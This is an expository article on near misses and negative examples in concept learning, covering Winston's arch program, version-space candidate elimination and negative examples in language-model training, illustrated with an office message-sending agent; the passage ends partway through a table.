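# Near misses and negative examples: how cases just outside a concept show where its boundary lies

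## Concepts, boundaries and negative examples

Concept learning means working out a general rule from cases labelled as falling inside or outside it. A near miss falls just outside the rule. It closely resembles a case that the rule covers but differs from it in one respect, or very few. Patrick Winston introduced the idea in 1970 with a program that learned what an arch is from scenes of toy blocks. McLure, Friedman and Forbus (2015), in *Extending Analogical Generalization with Near-Misses*, explain that limiting the differences, ideally to one, simplified the learner's search for conditions that every member of the category must meet. The idea has since become relevant to AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to send messages, run code or operate other software, because the people who deploy them often want to show them what they must not do.

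### Cases, features and concepts

A case is a single thing to classify, and a feature is a property on which cases can differ. In the lecture slides *Version Space Learning*, Williams (2007) uses cases with two features, size (large or small) and shape (triangle, square or circle), which gives six possible cases. A concept is the set of all cases that a rule covers. A positive example is a case labelled as belonging to the concept, and a negative example is a case labelled as not belonging to it.

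Different rules can describe the same concept. "Large" and "not small" are worded differently, but they cover the same set of three figures, so they describe one concept. A learner has to get the set right, and the wording of the rule matters only insofar as it helps them do that. The boundary of a concept separates the cases inside the set from those outside.

For an agent, the cases are actions in situations, and the concept is the set of actions it is allowed to take. People usually convey this set through demonstrations, which are recorded sequences of situations and actions that serve as examples, such as a log of how an experienced clerk handled a request. A negative demonstration is labeled "avoid this". A constraint is a condition on states or actions that the agent must not violate while it pursues its task. The robotics literature sometimes uses the word more broadly. *Maximum Likelihood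 Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes constraints as behaviors that are "expressly forbidden or infeasible", and it can be hard to tell the two apart from a recording alone. For example, a recording of a driver who never turns into a certain street doesn't show whether the street is one-way or blocked by a wall.

### Why examples leave the rule open

Six cases allow 2⁶ = 64 different concepts, since each case can be in or out. If a teacher labels five of them, two concepts still fit every label, and they differ only on the sixth case. In general, if the teacher has labeled *k* of *n* possible cases, 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ concepts remain, and any unlabeled case belongs to exactly half of them, so examples alone settle only the cases they contain. Williams points out that, for a learner that considers every possible rule, the most cautious rule that fits the labels treats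 all unseen cases as negative, the most permissive treats them all as positive, and the labels give no reason to prefer either. Labeling every case is impractical, because thirty yes-or-no features already produce more than a billion cases.

So the learner needs an assumption about what kind of rule to expect. The hypothesis space is the set of rules the learner can consider, and making it smaller allows the learner to generalize. Williams admits only rules that join feature values with "and", such as "large" or "large and circular". This cuts the 64 concepts to 13, counting the rule that covers everything and the rule that covers nothing. A large triangle and a large circle as positives, with a small circle as a negative, are then enough to identify "large". Without the restriction, the same three labels would leave eight possible concepts.

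The choice of cases matters as much. If the third case had been a large square labelled positive, the learner still could not have told "large" from "everything". The two remedies also depend on each other, since a teacher can choose an informative case only with some idea of which rules the learner is considering. The assumption can also exclude the true concept. If that concept is "large or triangular", it lies outside Williams's 13, and no number of examples will lead the learner to it.

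A small office example has the same structure. An agent sends messages on behalf of a company's staff, and three yes-or-no features describe each message:

- the recipient works inside the company;
- the attachment is public;
- a manager has given approval.

The agent's first demonstration is an allowed message that has all three features, since it sends a public document to a colleague with a manager's approval. Suppose the company's rule is a list of required features, and a message is allowed if it has every feature on the list. There are 2³ = 8 possible lists. One is empty, three contain one feature, three contain two, and one contains all three. All eight fit the demonstration because the message has every feature a list could include.

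The eight rules still disagree about each of the seven other kinds of message. The agent may send a confidential file to a stranger without anybody's approval under the empty list, but only messages of the kind it has already seen under the full list. Of the 256 possible concepts over the eight kinds of message, 128 fit the same demonstration, and the assumption narrows these to eight. But real offices break assumptions of this sort. For example, a company that lets staff write to outsiders when the attachment is public *or* a manager has approved follows a rule outside the eight.

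### Near misses and other kinds of failure

Suppose the company now labels a second message as forbidden: a public document sent, with approval, to an outsider. This is a near miss because it differs from the allowed message only in its recipient. A confidential document sent to an outsider without approval is a distant negative. It is also forbidden, but it differs from the allowed message in three ways, and any one or combination of them could be the reason.

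What counts as near depends on the features in use, and nobody has a list of features for ordinary text. Hamdan and Yuret (2025), in *How much do LLMs learn from negative examples?*, used plausibility instead. To the school science question "Which substance is a compound?", where the right answer is table salt, they attached three kinds of wrong answer: "salt water", an option on the test; "reduce the energy requirements", which answers a different science question; and "is playing the piano", which comes from a different test. They trained one copy of a language model on right answers and another on wrong ones, then picked the answer that the first copy rated most highly relative to the second. Training on plausible wrong answers brought accuracy to 81%. Even the piano kind brought it to 70%, compared with 66% from right answers alone. The advantage of near negatives makes sense for "salt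 water", which is a mixture, because pairing it with table salt isolates the distinction that the question tests. But a plausible wrong answer can also differ from the right one in many ways, so plausibility does not guarantee that a pair isolates one distinction.

In *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, Li and Zhao (2026) apply the one-difference idea to the workplace. They argue that organizations give an AI system the positive rule but leave out where it fails. Their example is a customer service policy of showing empathy to upset customers before discussing a solution. Experienced staff remember the customer who wanted to hear a refund amount and got angrier with each expression of sympathy. Li and Zhao propose recording such a failure next to a comparable success and narrowing the pair down until a single variable explains the different outcomes, in this case the type of need the customer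 had. The explanation "we misjudged what the customer needed" gives the next agent something to check before it acts, whereas "empathy was wrong" only gives it something to avoid. They concede that a pair of real incidents may have several possible explanations, and that someone who knows the domain must then choose among them.

Not every failure, though, is a negative example. Most work on teaching robots by demonstration assumes that the demonstrations succeed. In *Donut as I do*, Grollman and Billard (2011) instead used people's failed attempts at a task as examples of what not to do. According to *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019), their method required someone to label the attempts as failures and sort them by hand into those that overshot the goal and those that undershot it. The target then lies between the two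 groups. A random failure doesn't help locate the target, because its cause is unrelated to the rule being learned. For example, if an allowed message bounces because the mail server is down, an agent that classes the message as forbidden has learned something false.

*Beyond Outcome Feedback* (2026) presents a method in which a language model compares the least bad failed attempt at a task with the worst one and draws lessons for the next try, on the view that the least bad attempt may contain partial progress. That attempt may well be a near miss, but not necessarily, because coming closest to finishing the task doesn't always mean coming closest to what the rule allows.

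A low-quality example of a concept is still a positive example. An allowed message that is clumsy and a day late is a poor model to copy, but a learner that counts it as negative will draw the boundary too tightly. Hoang, Mai and colleagues (2025) make this distinction for agents that learn from recorded behavior in *Learning What to Do and What Not To Do*. Earlier methods imitated both expert and mediocre recordings, with different weights. No positive weight is appropriate for an unsafe lane change or a harmful treatment plan, so their method pushes the agent's behavior away from such recordings and pulls it toward the expert ones.

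Papers differ on what counts as a negative demonstration. In *Ergodic imitation* (2021), negative demonstrations can be unsuccessful, explicitly suboptimal, or both, so the category combines behaviour to improve with behaviour to avoid. *Learning from Demonstrations via Capability-Aware Goal Sampling* (2026) reports separate tests with imperfect successes and with failed attempts, and its method worked well with both. It did so by picking goals that were challenging but within reach, whichever kind of recording they came from. A method can be usefully robust to failed demonstrations in this way without learning from them where the boundary lies.

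### Three routes into a language model

A language model produces text one piece, or token, at a time. The probability of each possible next token depends on the text so far and on the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A negative example can affect these probabilities through the text or through the parameters. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (Di, Han and colleagues, 2026) sorts earlier work into three groups: prompting, fine-tuning (further training on chosen data) and reinforcement learning (training by reward and penalty).

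Prompting puts the example into the model's context, the text it reads before responding. This doesn't change the model's parameters, so the example has an effect only while it remains in the context. Google's *Prompt design strategies*, a guide for users of its Gemini models, advises that "you can tell the model what to do and not to do", and recommends always including examples. In one of its illustrations, the prompt shows a restaurant order with an output that lists only the items the customer asked for. The model then omits items the customer didn't order from its output for the next order, though no instruction tells it to. Because prompting depends on how the model reads its context, Di and colleagues consider it less effective for weaker models.

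Training on negative examples changes a model's parameters, so the effect persists when the examples are no longer in its input. Some developers have a stronger model correct the mistakes and train on the corrected versions, while others train on the bad examples and mark them as bad. A third option is to train on pairs of responses to the same request, one preferred and one rejected, so that the preferred response becomes more probable relative to the other. Di and colleagues use such pairs and deliberately make the rejected solutions hard to tell from correct ones. They argue that obvious errors help a model establish only coarse boundaries.

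A penalty uses the model's own output as the negative example. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025) gave two models mathematics problems, with a reward of +1 for a correct answer and −1 for an incorrect one. In one version of the experiment, they trained the models only on the incorrect answers. Each penalty lowers the probability of the tokens in the wrong answer and raises that of the alternatives, in proportion to how probable they already were. Training on penalties alone improved on the original models and often matched standard methods that also reward correct answers. The models never received a correct answer to copy, so the improvement had to come from good alternatives they could already produce.

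No one chooses the negative examples in this method, so whether they are near misses depends on which mistakes the model makes. Every token in an incorrect response receives the same −1, so an error in the last line also penalizes the correct steps before it.

### When a negative example helps

A recurring question in research on negative examples, from Winston's blocks to present-day agents, is when a negative example settles what was meant and when it adds doubt.

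In the message example, as long as the eight rules are fixed and the labels are correct, a forbidden message can eliminate rules or leave the set of candidates unchanged, but it cannot enlarge it. Agents at work seldom have such a short, fixed list. An agent told that it should not have sent a certain message may start to consider the hour, the tone or a client's name in the second paragraph, none of which it had thought relevant before. Li and Zhao count this among the uses of failure, since an incident can expose a variable that the written rule left out. But an incident can just as easily leave the agent with more possible explanations than it had at the start.

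An example can also affect a model in ways that have little to do with its label. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, found that small language models were more likely to repeat a failed command when agent software recorded the command and its error message in their context. The probability that they would choose it from four candidate actions rose from 0.06 to 0.54.

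## Winston's program for learning from near misses

Winston described his arch program in *Learning structural descriptions from examples*, his 1970 doctoral thesis at MIT, and again in a 1975 book chapter with the same title. The program could also learn other structures, such as tables and houses, from a few examples each. Minsky and Papert (1971), in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*, contrasted this kind of learning with theories in which learners improve through many small adjustments. Each example in Winston's lessons makes a definite change to the description of the concept, so a lesson can be as short as four scenes.

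### From drawings to networks

The program starts from a line drawing. An earlier program by Adolfo Guzman groups the regions of the drawing into separate bodies, and Winston's program identifies what kind of block each body is and how the blocks relate to each other. It stores the result as a network, in which nodes stand for blocks and labeled links for relations such as "supports" or "is a brick". The network for a simple arch has a node for each of three bricks and a "supports" link from each upright to the top. The network leaves out exact measurements, so two arches that look quite different can have the same network.

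To compare two scenes, the program first uses rules of thumb to match the blocks in one with the blocks in the other. It then attaches a note to each pair, recording, for example, that one top is a brick and the other a wedge. Everything the program learns comes from these notes, so a bad pairing would mislead it. If it paired an upright in one scene with the top in the other, it would find differences that have nothing to do with arches.

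### The arch lesson

The teacher first shows two standing bricks with a third lying across them, and labels the scene an arch. The program stores the network as its model of "arch". The model includes the facts that the top is a brick, that the uprights support it and that the uprights stand apart, but doesn't yet distinguish which of these are essential to an arch and which are accidental.

The teacher next shows a scene labeled "not an arch", with the same bricks but with uprights that no longer support the top. The program compares the scene with its model, finds that the scene lacks the "supports" links, and changes those links in the model to "must support".

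In the third scene the uprights support the top again, but they touch each other. Without the teacher's label, the program would mistake this scene for an arch. Minsky and Papert explain that it compares an unfamiliar scene with every description in its memory, including those for tables and towers, and that the arch is the closest match here. Once the teacher labels the scene "not an arch", the program finds a "touches" link that the model lacks and adds it to the model as forbidden. Minsky and Papert give the two near misses in the opposite order, but the final description is the same because each one changes a different link.

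The fourth scene is an arch with a wedge on top instead of a brick. It is a positive example, so the model has to become more general. Winston's program searches its memory for the smallest existing class that contains both shapes, which is "prism". The most cautious change would be to invent a class called "brick or wedge". If the teacher then showed an arch topped with a pyramid, the smallest existing class containing all three shapes would be "object", so any object could be the top.

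After four scenes, the program defines an arch as a prism on two upright blocks, which must support it and must not touch each other. Minsky and Papert concede that this isn't quite an adult's idea of an arch, since it doesn't mention the opening in the middle. They also expected the program to accept arches with other kinds of blocks as uprights, because no near miss had made the shape of the uprights a requirement.

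### The updates and what triggers them

MIT later taught the method as a set of named updates. A class recording, *mega recitation 7 near misses arch learning*, lists six of them and applies them to lamps. It starts from a table lamp with an incandescent bulb, a shade, a flat base and a height of exactly 24 inches. The table illustrates three of the updates with the arch lesson and the rest with more imaginary lamps.

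| Update | What triggers it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Require a link | A near miss lacks a link that the model has | The uprights must support the top |
| Forbid a link | A near miss has a link that the model lacks | The uprights must not touch |
| Climb a category tree | A positive example has a different kind of part, and a known category covers both kinds | "Brick" becomes "prism" |
| Enlarge a set | A positive example has a different kind of part, and no suitable category covers both kinds | The bulb may be incandescent or fluorescent |
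| Drop a link | A positive example lacks a link that the model has, or the permitted kinds already include every possibility | A lamp without a shade is still a lamp |
| Widen an interval | A positive example has a number outside the model's range | The height may be 24 to 30 inches |

Negative examples trigger only the first two updates, which make the model stricter, while positive examples trigger the other four, which make it more permissive. A lesson therefore needs both kinds. If the teacher showed only properly supported arches, even fifty of them, the model would still contain "supports" rather than "must support".

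How far a positive example loosens the model depends on the categories the program already has. Minsky and Papert illustrate this with a lesson on columns that starts with a stack of three blocks. Over the next four scenes, the program learns that the blocks must line up, that they may be wedges, that each must rest on the one below and that together they must form a group. The last scene is a column of four blocks. The smallest class in the program's memory that contains both three and four is "integer", so it concludes from this one scene that a column may have any number of blocks. Minsky and Papert say that whether this is too rash depends on what other concepts the program has. It would have generalized less if it had a concept of "small integer".

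### Why one difference at a time

A positive example can differ from the model in several ways at once. If a wedge-topped arch also has uprights of an unfamiliar shape, the label "arch" shows that both differences are acceptable, and the program can loosen the model in both places. When a negative example has several differences, like the distant negative in the office, the label doesn't show which of them matters.

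When a negative example has several differences, the program ranks them and acts on the most important. For blocks, support and contact should count for more than color or the shape of a particular block. This ranking is knowledge about blocks built into the program before the lesson begins. Minsky and Papert warn that other subjects may need different priorities, without which learning could be "slow or simply wrong". For the office agent, the ranking would have to specify whether the recipient of a message generally matters more than a manager's approval. It is much less obvious how to write that down in advance, so negatives with several differences become a serious problem for agents.

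A teacher can sometimes avoid the problem by changing the order of the examples. If the teacher follows the first arch with a failed arch whose wedge isn't supported by the uprights, the failed arch differs from the model in two ways, the shape of the top and the missing support. If the teacher shows a proper arch with a wedge on top before the failed one, the model already allows any prism there, and the failed arch differs only in its support. Whether a scene is a near miss for this program therefore depends on the current model as well as on the concept.

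### What the program needs from its teacher

Winston later supervised a master's thesis on how a teacher can use near misses. For the thesis, *Using Near Misses to Teach Concepts to a Human Intelligence System*, Barnwell (2018) built a program called STUDENT that learns concepts from short English sentences. To teach it "revenge", the teacher starts with an example in which Mary harms Sue, which leads to Sue harming Mary. Two more positive examples swap in other people, and the program learns that anyone can fill either role. In the fourth example, which is negative, Sue harms Mary *accidentally*. That word is the only difference, so the program learns to exclude accidental harm.

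STUDENT is stricter than Winston's program because even a positive example must differ from the model by a single change. Otherwise, STUDENT learns nothing and reports this to the teacher.

Barnwell lists conditions for such lessons, drawing largely on earlier work by Kurt VanLehn. The teacher's information must be accurate, the examples must not contradict each other, and the first ones should not be edge cases. The teacher should also avoid coincidental features. For example, a square is a bad first example of a rectangle because a student may conclude that the sides have to be equal. In return, the student can assume that any striking feature of an example is there for a reason. Barnwell acknowledges that this leaves the program wholly dependent on the teacher.

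The arch lesson depends heavily on these conditions. If the teacher mistakenly labels the wedge-topped scene "not an arch" right after the first arch, the program will require a brick on top. One wrong label is enough to add a false requirement because each example changes the model outright.

The order of the examples also matters, because Winston's program works from a single description of the concept. The later candidate-elimination method instead keeps track of all the rules that still fit the examples. Minsky and Papert write that examples in the wrong order could put Winston's program "irreparably off the track", so that the teacher might have to go back several steps or start again.

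The program must also be able to represent the features that the teacher uses to judge examples. Winston's program can recognize support, contact and relative position from the start. If a teacher rejected an arch because it was too narrow for a toy car, and the program had no way to represent width, the rejected scene could have the same network as an accepted one, leaving the program no difference to learn from. If the rejected scene also had a wedge on top, the program would wrongly treat the wedge as the reason for the rejection.

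### A system that finds its own near misses

Minsky and Papert had already considered how a learner might manage without a teacher. They imagined a child trying to build an obstacle that a toy car can pass only with some difficulty. The car can't pass if the uprights touch, and it passes too easily if the supports are missing, so the child learns from playing roughly what Winston's teacher would have said about each structure. But the child has to be able to tell why a structure failed, and Minsky and Papert thought a child alone was unlikely to succeed in just four tries.

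In 2010, McLure, Friedman and Forbus of Northwestern University's Qualitative Reasoning Group built a system that takes over a different part of the teacher's job, choosing which examples to compare. *Learning concepts from sketches via analogical generalization and near-misses* describes how the system learns from a stream of labeled sketches. A person draws and labels each part of an object, and the software computes spatial relations such as "above" and "touches directly".

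For each new positive example, the system searches its memory for a similar negative one, and for each new negative example, it searches for the most similar positive example or generalization. If the two are similar enough, it treats them as a near miss and matches up their parts. The system also assumes that no object belongs to two concepts, so every bridge counts as a negative example of an arch, which provides extra negatives without anyone having to draw them for the purpose.

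From each pair, the system derives two kinds of condition, which correspond to Winston's required and forbidden links. Anything found only in the positive example becomes a possible requirement, and anything found only in the negative example becomes a possible ground for exclusion. Winston's program ranks the differences and chooses one, but this system provisionally treats them all as important and uses later positive examples to remove the mistakes.

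One of the pairs contained an arch with a wedge on top and a false arch with a block on top and touching uprights. From this pair, the system derived the incorrect rule that an arch needs a wedge. It also derived an exclusion that was too narrow, because it ruled out a structure only if it had both a block on top and adjacent, touching uprights. The system then merged the first arch with another that had a block on top, which removed the wedge requirement because it wasn't true of both arches. The second arch had already produced a simpler exclusion based only on the adjacent, touching uprights, and the system kept that one and discarded the narrower version.

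To test the system, McLure and colleagues drew 44 sketches covering six concepts: arches, bridges, triangles, squares, and the bones of an arm and a leg. Sixteen of the sketches were false arches, triangles or squares that closely resembled real ones. According to the companion paper by McLure, Friedman and Forbus, *Combining progressive alignment and near-misses to learn concepts from sketches*, they divided the sketches into four groups with the same mix of categories. They trained the system on three groups, had it classify the fourth, and repeated this until it had classified every sketch once.

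| | Similarity alone | With near-miss analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Correct classifications | 79% | 86% |
| False positives | 8 | 2 |
| False negatives | 1 | 4 |

Similarity alone mostly failed by accepting sketches it should have rejected, as one would expect with so many near misses among them. Near-miss analysis removed six of these errors but added three wrong rejections, because some of the conditions it produced were too strict. The net gain of three sketches out of 44 is weak evidence for a general claim about accuracy, and the change in the kind of error is more informative. McLure and colleagues expected more training examples to loosen the overly strict conditions, but they didn't test this.

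The system relaxed two of the limits on Winston's program. The teacher no longer has to construct each negative example to fit the current model, because the system can find a suitable comparison in its memory. The system can also keep several descriptions of one concept, such as one for suspension bridges and another for beam bridges, instead of a single description that covers both.

The system still relied a good deal on people. Every sketch needed a correct label, and the researchers made sure the input always included the correct relations between parts. They had also drawn the false arches to resemble real ones, so the system could find plenty of near misses in memory.

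## Version spaces and what each negative example eliminates

*Version Spaces* (Mitchell, 1977) introduced candidate elimination, which, unlike Winston's program, never has to undo an earlier choice. The rules that fit every example so far form the version space, and each new example removes those it contradicts. Mitchell discussed the method's use in Meta-DENDRAL, a program that learned rules for chemical spectroscopy, which identifies compounds from physical measurements.

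Keeping all the candidates also lets us count how many an example eliminates, and so measure the value of a near miss.

### Two boundaries instead of a long list

The number of lists that fit the first allowed message doubles with each added feature, so storing them one by one soon becomes impractical. Candidate elimination avoids this by ordering the rules. One rule is more general than another if it covers every case the other does. In the office, "approved" is more general than "approved and sent to a colleague". Some pairs, such as "approved" and "sent to a colleague", have no order because each rule allows messages that the other forbids.

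The specific boundary, S, contains the most specific rules in the version space, and the general boundary, G, contains the most general ones. *Learning as Refining the Hypothesis Space*, a section of the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents*, states that a rule belongs to the version space exactly when it is at least as general as some rule in S and at least as specific as some rule in G. The program can therefore store only the two boundaries.

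At the start, S contains only the rule that forbids everything and G only the rule that allows everything. The program then takes the examples one at a time:

1. If the example is positive, the program deletes every rule in G that excludes it. It replaces each rule in S that excludes it with the smallest generalizations that include it, as long as these are still at least as specific as some rule in G.
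2. If the example is negative, the program deletes every rule in S that includes it. It replaces each rule in G that includes it with the smallest specializations that exclude it, as long as these are still at least as general as some rule in S.
3. The program tidies up by deleting any rule in S that is more general than another rule in S, and any rule in G that is more specific than another rule in G.

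Positive examples raise S, and negative examples lower G. The program has converged when S and G contain the same single rule. No other candidate is left then, so further correct examples can't change the result.

Suppose the company's actual rule is that a message needs a recipient inside the company and a manager's approval. Four messages are enough for the program to find it:

| Message | Label | S requires | G requires | Rules left |
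|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public document to a colleague, approved | Allowed | Inside, public, approved | Nothing | 8 |
| Public document to a colleague, not approved | Forbidden | Inside, public, approved | Approved | 4 |
| Confidential document to a colleague, approved | Allowed | Inside, approved | Approved | 2 |
| Public document to an outsider, approved | Forbidden | Inside, approved | Inside, approved | 1 |

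The boundaries are useful before they meet. After the second message, every remaining rule forbids the four kinds of message that lack approval and allows the kind in the first demonstration. The rules differ only on the other three kinds. An agent could refuse to send messages that lack approval, send the kind in the first demonstration, and ask about the other three, though choosing the best question takes further work.

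In lecture notes on the method, Riddle (1999) points out that the order of the examples doesn't affect the final result, which removes one of the main weaknesses of Winston's program. The method still converges on the right rule only if the labels contain no errors and the hypothesis space contains that rule.

### Counting the eliminated rules

After the first allowed message, all eight lists of requirements are still possible. If the next message is forbidden and lacks only approval, it eliminates the four lists that don't include approval. A forbidden message that lacks approval and goes to an outsider eliminates only two, the empty list and the list that requires only a public attachment. If the forbidden message lacks all three features, it eliminates just the empty list.

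The same reasoning works for any number of features. Suppose the first allowed message has all *n* features, so 2ⁿ lists fit it, and a second message lacks *k* of those features. A list allows the second message only if none of the *k* missing features is on it. Each of the other *n* − *k* features can be on the list or off it, so 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ lists allow the second message, a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of the total. The company eliminates those lists if it labels the message forbidden, and all the others if it labels the message allowed.

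More distant examples therefore eliminate more lists if they are positive and fewer if they are negative. With ten features, there are 1,024 possible lists. A negative that lacks one feature eliminates 512 of them, and a negative that lacks all ten eliminates only one. A positive that lacks one feature leaves 512 lists, while a positive that lacks all ten leaves only the empty list, which completes the lesson. As in the arch lesson, a positive shows that none of its differences matter, whereas a negative shows only that at least one does.

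A strict rule allows no distant positives. If all lists are equally likely, the chance that a message lacking *k* features is allowed is also 2⁻ᵏ. A message that lacks five features is therefore forbidden 31 times out of 32, and the label "forbidden" eliminates only one list in 32. An agent that learns from unselected messages will see many distant negatives that teach it very little.

For later examples, *k* should count only the features that are still in doubt. Once the agent knows that approval is required, another forbidden message without approval eliminates nothing, however closely it resembles an allowed one. The fraction is also exact only while the remaining lists include every combination of the features in doubt, which stays true after positives and near misses but not after distant negatives. For example, a forbidden message that lacks all three features leaves seven lists, and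 a second one that lacks two of them then eliminates one list in seven rather than one in four.

The result also holds when a rule can require a feature to be absent, such as requiring that a message *not* mention a client. The first allowed message shows which value of each feature a rule could require, and the count then proceeds the same way.

This depends on giving every list equal weight. Suppose the agent is already 99% sure that approval is required, and thinks each of the other two features has an independent 50% chance of being required. A forbidden message that lacks only approval then eliminates lists with a combined probability of 1%, whereas one that lacks the other two features eliminates 25%. So a distant negative that lacks doubtful features can eliminate more than a near miss that lacks a feature the agent was already almost sure about. But it can never eliminate more than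 a near miss that lacks just one of the same features, because every list that allows the distant message also allows the nearer one.

### Negative examples with several explanations

In *An Analytical Comparison of Some Rule-Learning Programs*, Bundy, Silver and Plummer (1985) define nearness by the number of differences that could still matter. An example with one such difference is a near miss, and an example with more is a far miss. They use a program that learns when to put "a" before a noun. It has correctly produced "a ball" and incorrectly produced "a balls". If the program's features cover only number and definiteness, the pair differs only in number, and the program learns that the noun must be singular. If the features also include tense, and the first sentence was about the past while the second wasn't, tense is a second possible explanation, so the same mistake is a far miss.

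Bundy and colleagues list five ways to handle a far miss. The program can guess one explanation and revisit that guess if it fails, form a separate rule for each explanation, ask the teacher, or ignore the example. The teacher can also arrange the lesson so that far misses don't come up, which is how Bundy and colleagues describe Winston's approach.

Candidate elimination keeps a rule in G for each possible explanation of a negative example. *Artificial Intelligence: Foundations of Computational Agents* illustrates this with a program that predicts which articles a person will read. The person reads two non-academic articles about crime and then skips an academic one that isn't about crime. G now contains two rules, one for articles about crime and one for non-academic articles. The person later reads an academic article about crime, which eliminates the rule for non-academic articles. After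 five articles, the only rules left are "crime" and "crime, but not local", and they disagree only about local crime stories.

As in the arch lesson, a positive example can turn a far miss into a near miss, so Bundy and colleagues recommend showing the positives first. Candidate elimination produces the same final version space in either order, but G holds fewer explanations along the way if the positives come first.

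Smith and Rosenbloom (1990), in *Incremental Non-Backtracking Focusing*, proved a stronger result about near misses. If a set of examples is enough to identify the rule, its positives and near misses are enough without the far misses. Their proof covers features whose values form a category tree, like Winston's bricks and prisms, but the reason is easiest to see with lists of requirements. Suppose the examples leave only the list "inside, approved". A negative example must have eliminated the shorter list "inside", because that list allows every positive that the longer one allows. The negative must have been a forbidden, unapproved message to a colleague. It lacks exactly one feature on the final list, so it is a near miss once the positives have shown that the other features don't matter. Every required feature needs its own near miss, so even the smallest teaching set for such a rule must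 include one for each.

### The cost of keeping every explanation

Far misses can also make G too large to store. Suppose a company describes messages with twenty features, arranged in ten pairs, and labels ten messages forbidden. Each forbidden message lacks both features of a different pair and has all the others. Any list of requirements that excludes all ten messages must include at least one feature from each pair, so G contains a list for every way of choosing one feature per pair. Ten negatives therefore produce 2¹⁰ = 1,024 lists, and thirty pairs with thirty negatives would produce more than a billion. If each of the ten forbidden messages had lacked only one feature of its pair, G would contain a single list of ten requirements.

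In *Learning Conjunctive Concepts in Structural Domains* (1989), Haussler reports that he proved this exponential growth of G in 1988 for rules that join conditions with "and". When each case is a single object, S never contains more than one such rule, because there is only one way to loosen a rule's conditions just enough to admit a new positive example.

Scenes with several objects are harder, since the program must also work out which object a rule refers to. Haussler constructed lessons with two objects per scene, 2*n* features and 2*n* + 2 examples. Each lesson leaves 2ⁿ rules, none more general than another, so S and G each contain all of them. Even deciding whether any rule fits such a lesson is NP-complete, so no known algorithm for it is fast on every input. A message with two attachments raises the same difficulty if the company's rule requires at least one attachment to meet certain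 conditions.

VanLehn (1989) reports in *Efficient Specialization of Relational Concepts* that Sierra, a program that learned procedures from examples, often took 30 hours or more to process a few negative examples. To update G, Sierra had to find combinations of conditions that would exclude the new negative example. It had 30 to 150 conditions to choose from, and it checked each combination against the example with a slow matching procedure.

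VanLehn, with help from Johan de Kleer, replaced that check with one that worked out in advance which ways of matching the example each condition would block. It stored the answers as strings of bits, which a computer can combine very quickly. The same updates then took a minute or two. This made larger problems feasible, although the number of combinations could still grow exponentially.

A learner that needs only one workable rule does not need to store G. Haussler (1986), in *Quantifying the inductive bias in concept learning*, showed that finding the shortest list of requirements that fits the examples is too hard to do efficiently in general, and proposed an approximation. The program first finds the conditions that all the positives satisfy, then repeatedly adds to its list whichever one excludes the most remaining negatives. If forty of fifty forbidden messages lacked approval, and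 no other condition excluded as many, the program would start with approval. When the shortest list has *p* requirements and there are *m* negatives, this method finds one with at most roughly *p* log *m*. It makes good use of many far misses at once, but the learner has no record of which other rules would also have fitted.

*Polynomial-Time Learning with Version Spaces* (Hirsh, 1992) describes how to represent the whole version space without the work of computing G, by keeping S and replacing G with a list of the negative examples. To see whether a new message must be forbidden, the program can loosen S just enough to allow it and then check whether the looser rule also allows anything on the list. If it does, no remaining rule allows the new message. For features with category trees, the method's running time grows only polynomially with the amount of data.

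Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt (1997), in *Version Spaces Without Boundary Sets*, dropped S as well. Their approach works directly on the labeled examples, using a procedure that checks whether any rule in the hypothesis space fits a given set of labels. To classify a new message, the program adds it to the examples as "allowed" and runs the procedure, then does the same with "forbidden". If only one label is possible, that label must be right. If both are possible, the message could be either. Hirsh, Mishra and Pitt (2004), in *Version spaces and the consistency problem*, showed that efficient reasoning with version spaces is possible if and only if this procedure is efficient. An enormous G is therefore a problem for one way of storing the version space, but doesn't by itself make the learning problem hard. The two-object scenes remain hard under either approach.

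### Wrong labels

As with Winston's program, one wrong label can do lasting damage, because candidate elimination never restores a deleted rule. Suppose that right after the first demonstration, a supervisor mistakenly labels an approved confidential message to a colleague as forbidden. Only rules that require attachments to be public remain. If the program then receives correct near misses for approval and for the recipient, it converges on a rule with all three requirements. S and G now agree, and the agent refuses legitimate confidential messages from then on.

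If the company later labels another approved confidential message to a colleague as allowed, no rule fits all the labels, so the version space is empty. This shows that something is wrong, but not what. Bundy and colleagues point out that such a contradiction can come from a wrong label, a rule that needs "or", or a missing feature, and that each requires a different repair.

Hirsh's *Incremental Version-Space Merging* drops the requirement that every rule in a version space fit the data exactly. The program builds a separate version space for each piece of information and keeps the rules they all share. A written policy that every message needs approval can then be used alongside the examples, since it corresponds to the four lists that include approval. If the data are unreliable, the version space for an example can also include rules that fit a slightly different version of that example.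 Hong and Tseng (1997) note in *A Generalized Version Space Learning Algorithm for Noisy and Uncertain Data* that this assumes a known limit on how far the recorded values can be off. That assumption is reasonable for a petal measurement, but less so for a supervisor's mistake, which could affect any message.

Hong and Tseng's method scores rules instead of deleting them. A rule in S gains points for the positive examples it includes, and a rule in G gains points for the negative examples it excludes. The program keeps a fixed number of the best rules in each boundary, and the user decides how to weight including positives against excluding negatives. A teacher can also attach a degree of certainty to each label.

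Hong and Tseng tested the method on 150 iris flowers from three species, averaging over 100 random divisions of the data. It classified 96% correctly, the same as Hirsh's merging, without needing a limit on the errors. Its accuracy stopped improving once S held about five rules and G about 25. They explain that G needs more rules because there are usually more ways to exclude a case than to include one. The method tolerates mistakes, but it can discard the best rule if the user keeps too few candidates.

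### Rules with "or"

Correct labels can also empty the version space if the company's rule isn't a list of requirements. Suppose the company allows a message if the attachment is public *or* a manager has approved it. The agent sees one allowed message without approval and another with a confidential attachment, so it drops both requirements. When the company then forbids an unapproved message that sends a colleague a confidential attachment, the agent has no requirement left that could exclude it.

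The obvious remedy is a larger hypothesis space, but what a negative example teaches then depends on how much larger. After the same first demonstration, a forbidden message eliminates the following numbers of rules:

| Features the forbidden message lacks | Lists of requirements (8 fit) | Rules with "and" and "or" but no "not" (19 fit) | All possible rules (128 fit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 4 | 14 | 64 |
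| Two | 2 | 6 | 64 |
| Three | 1 | 1 | 64 |

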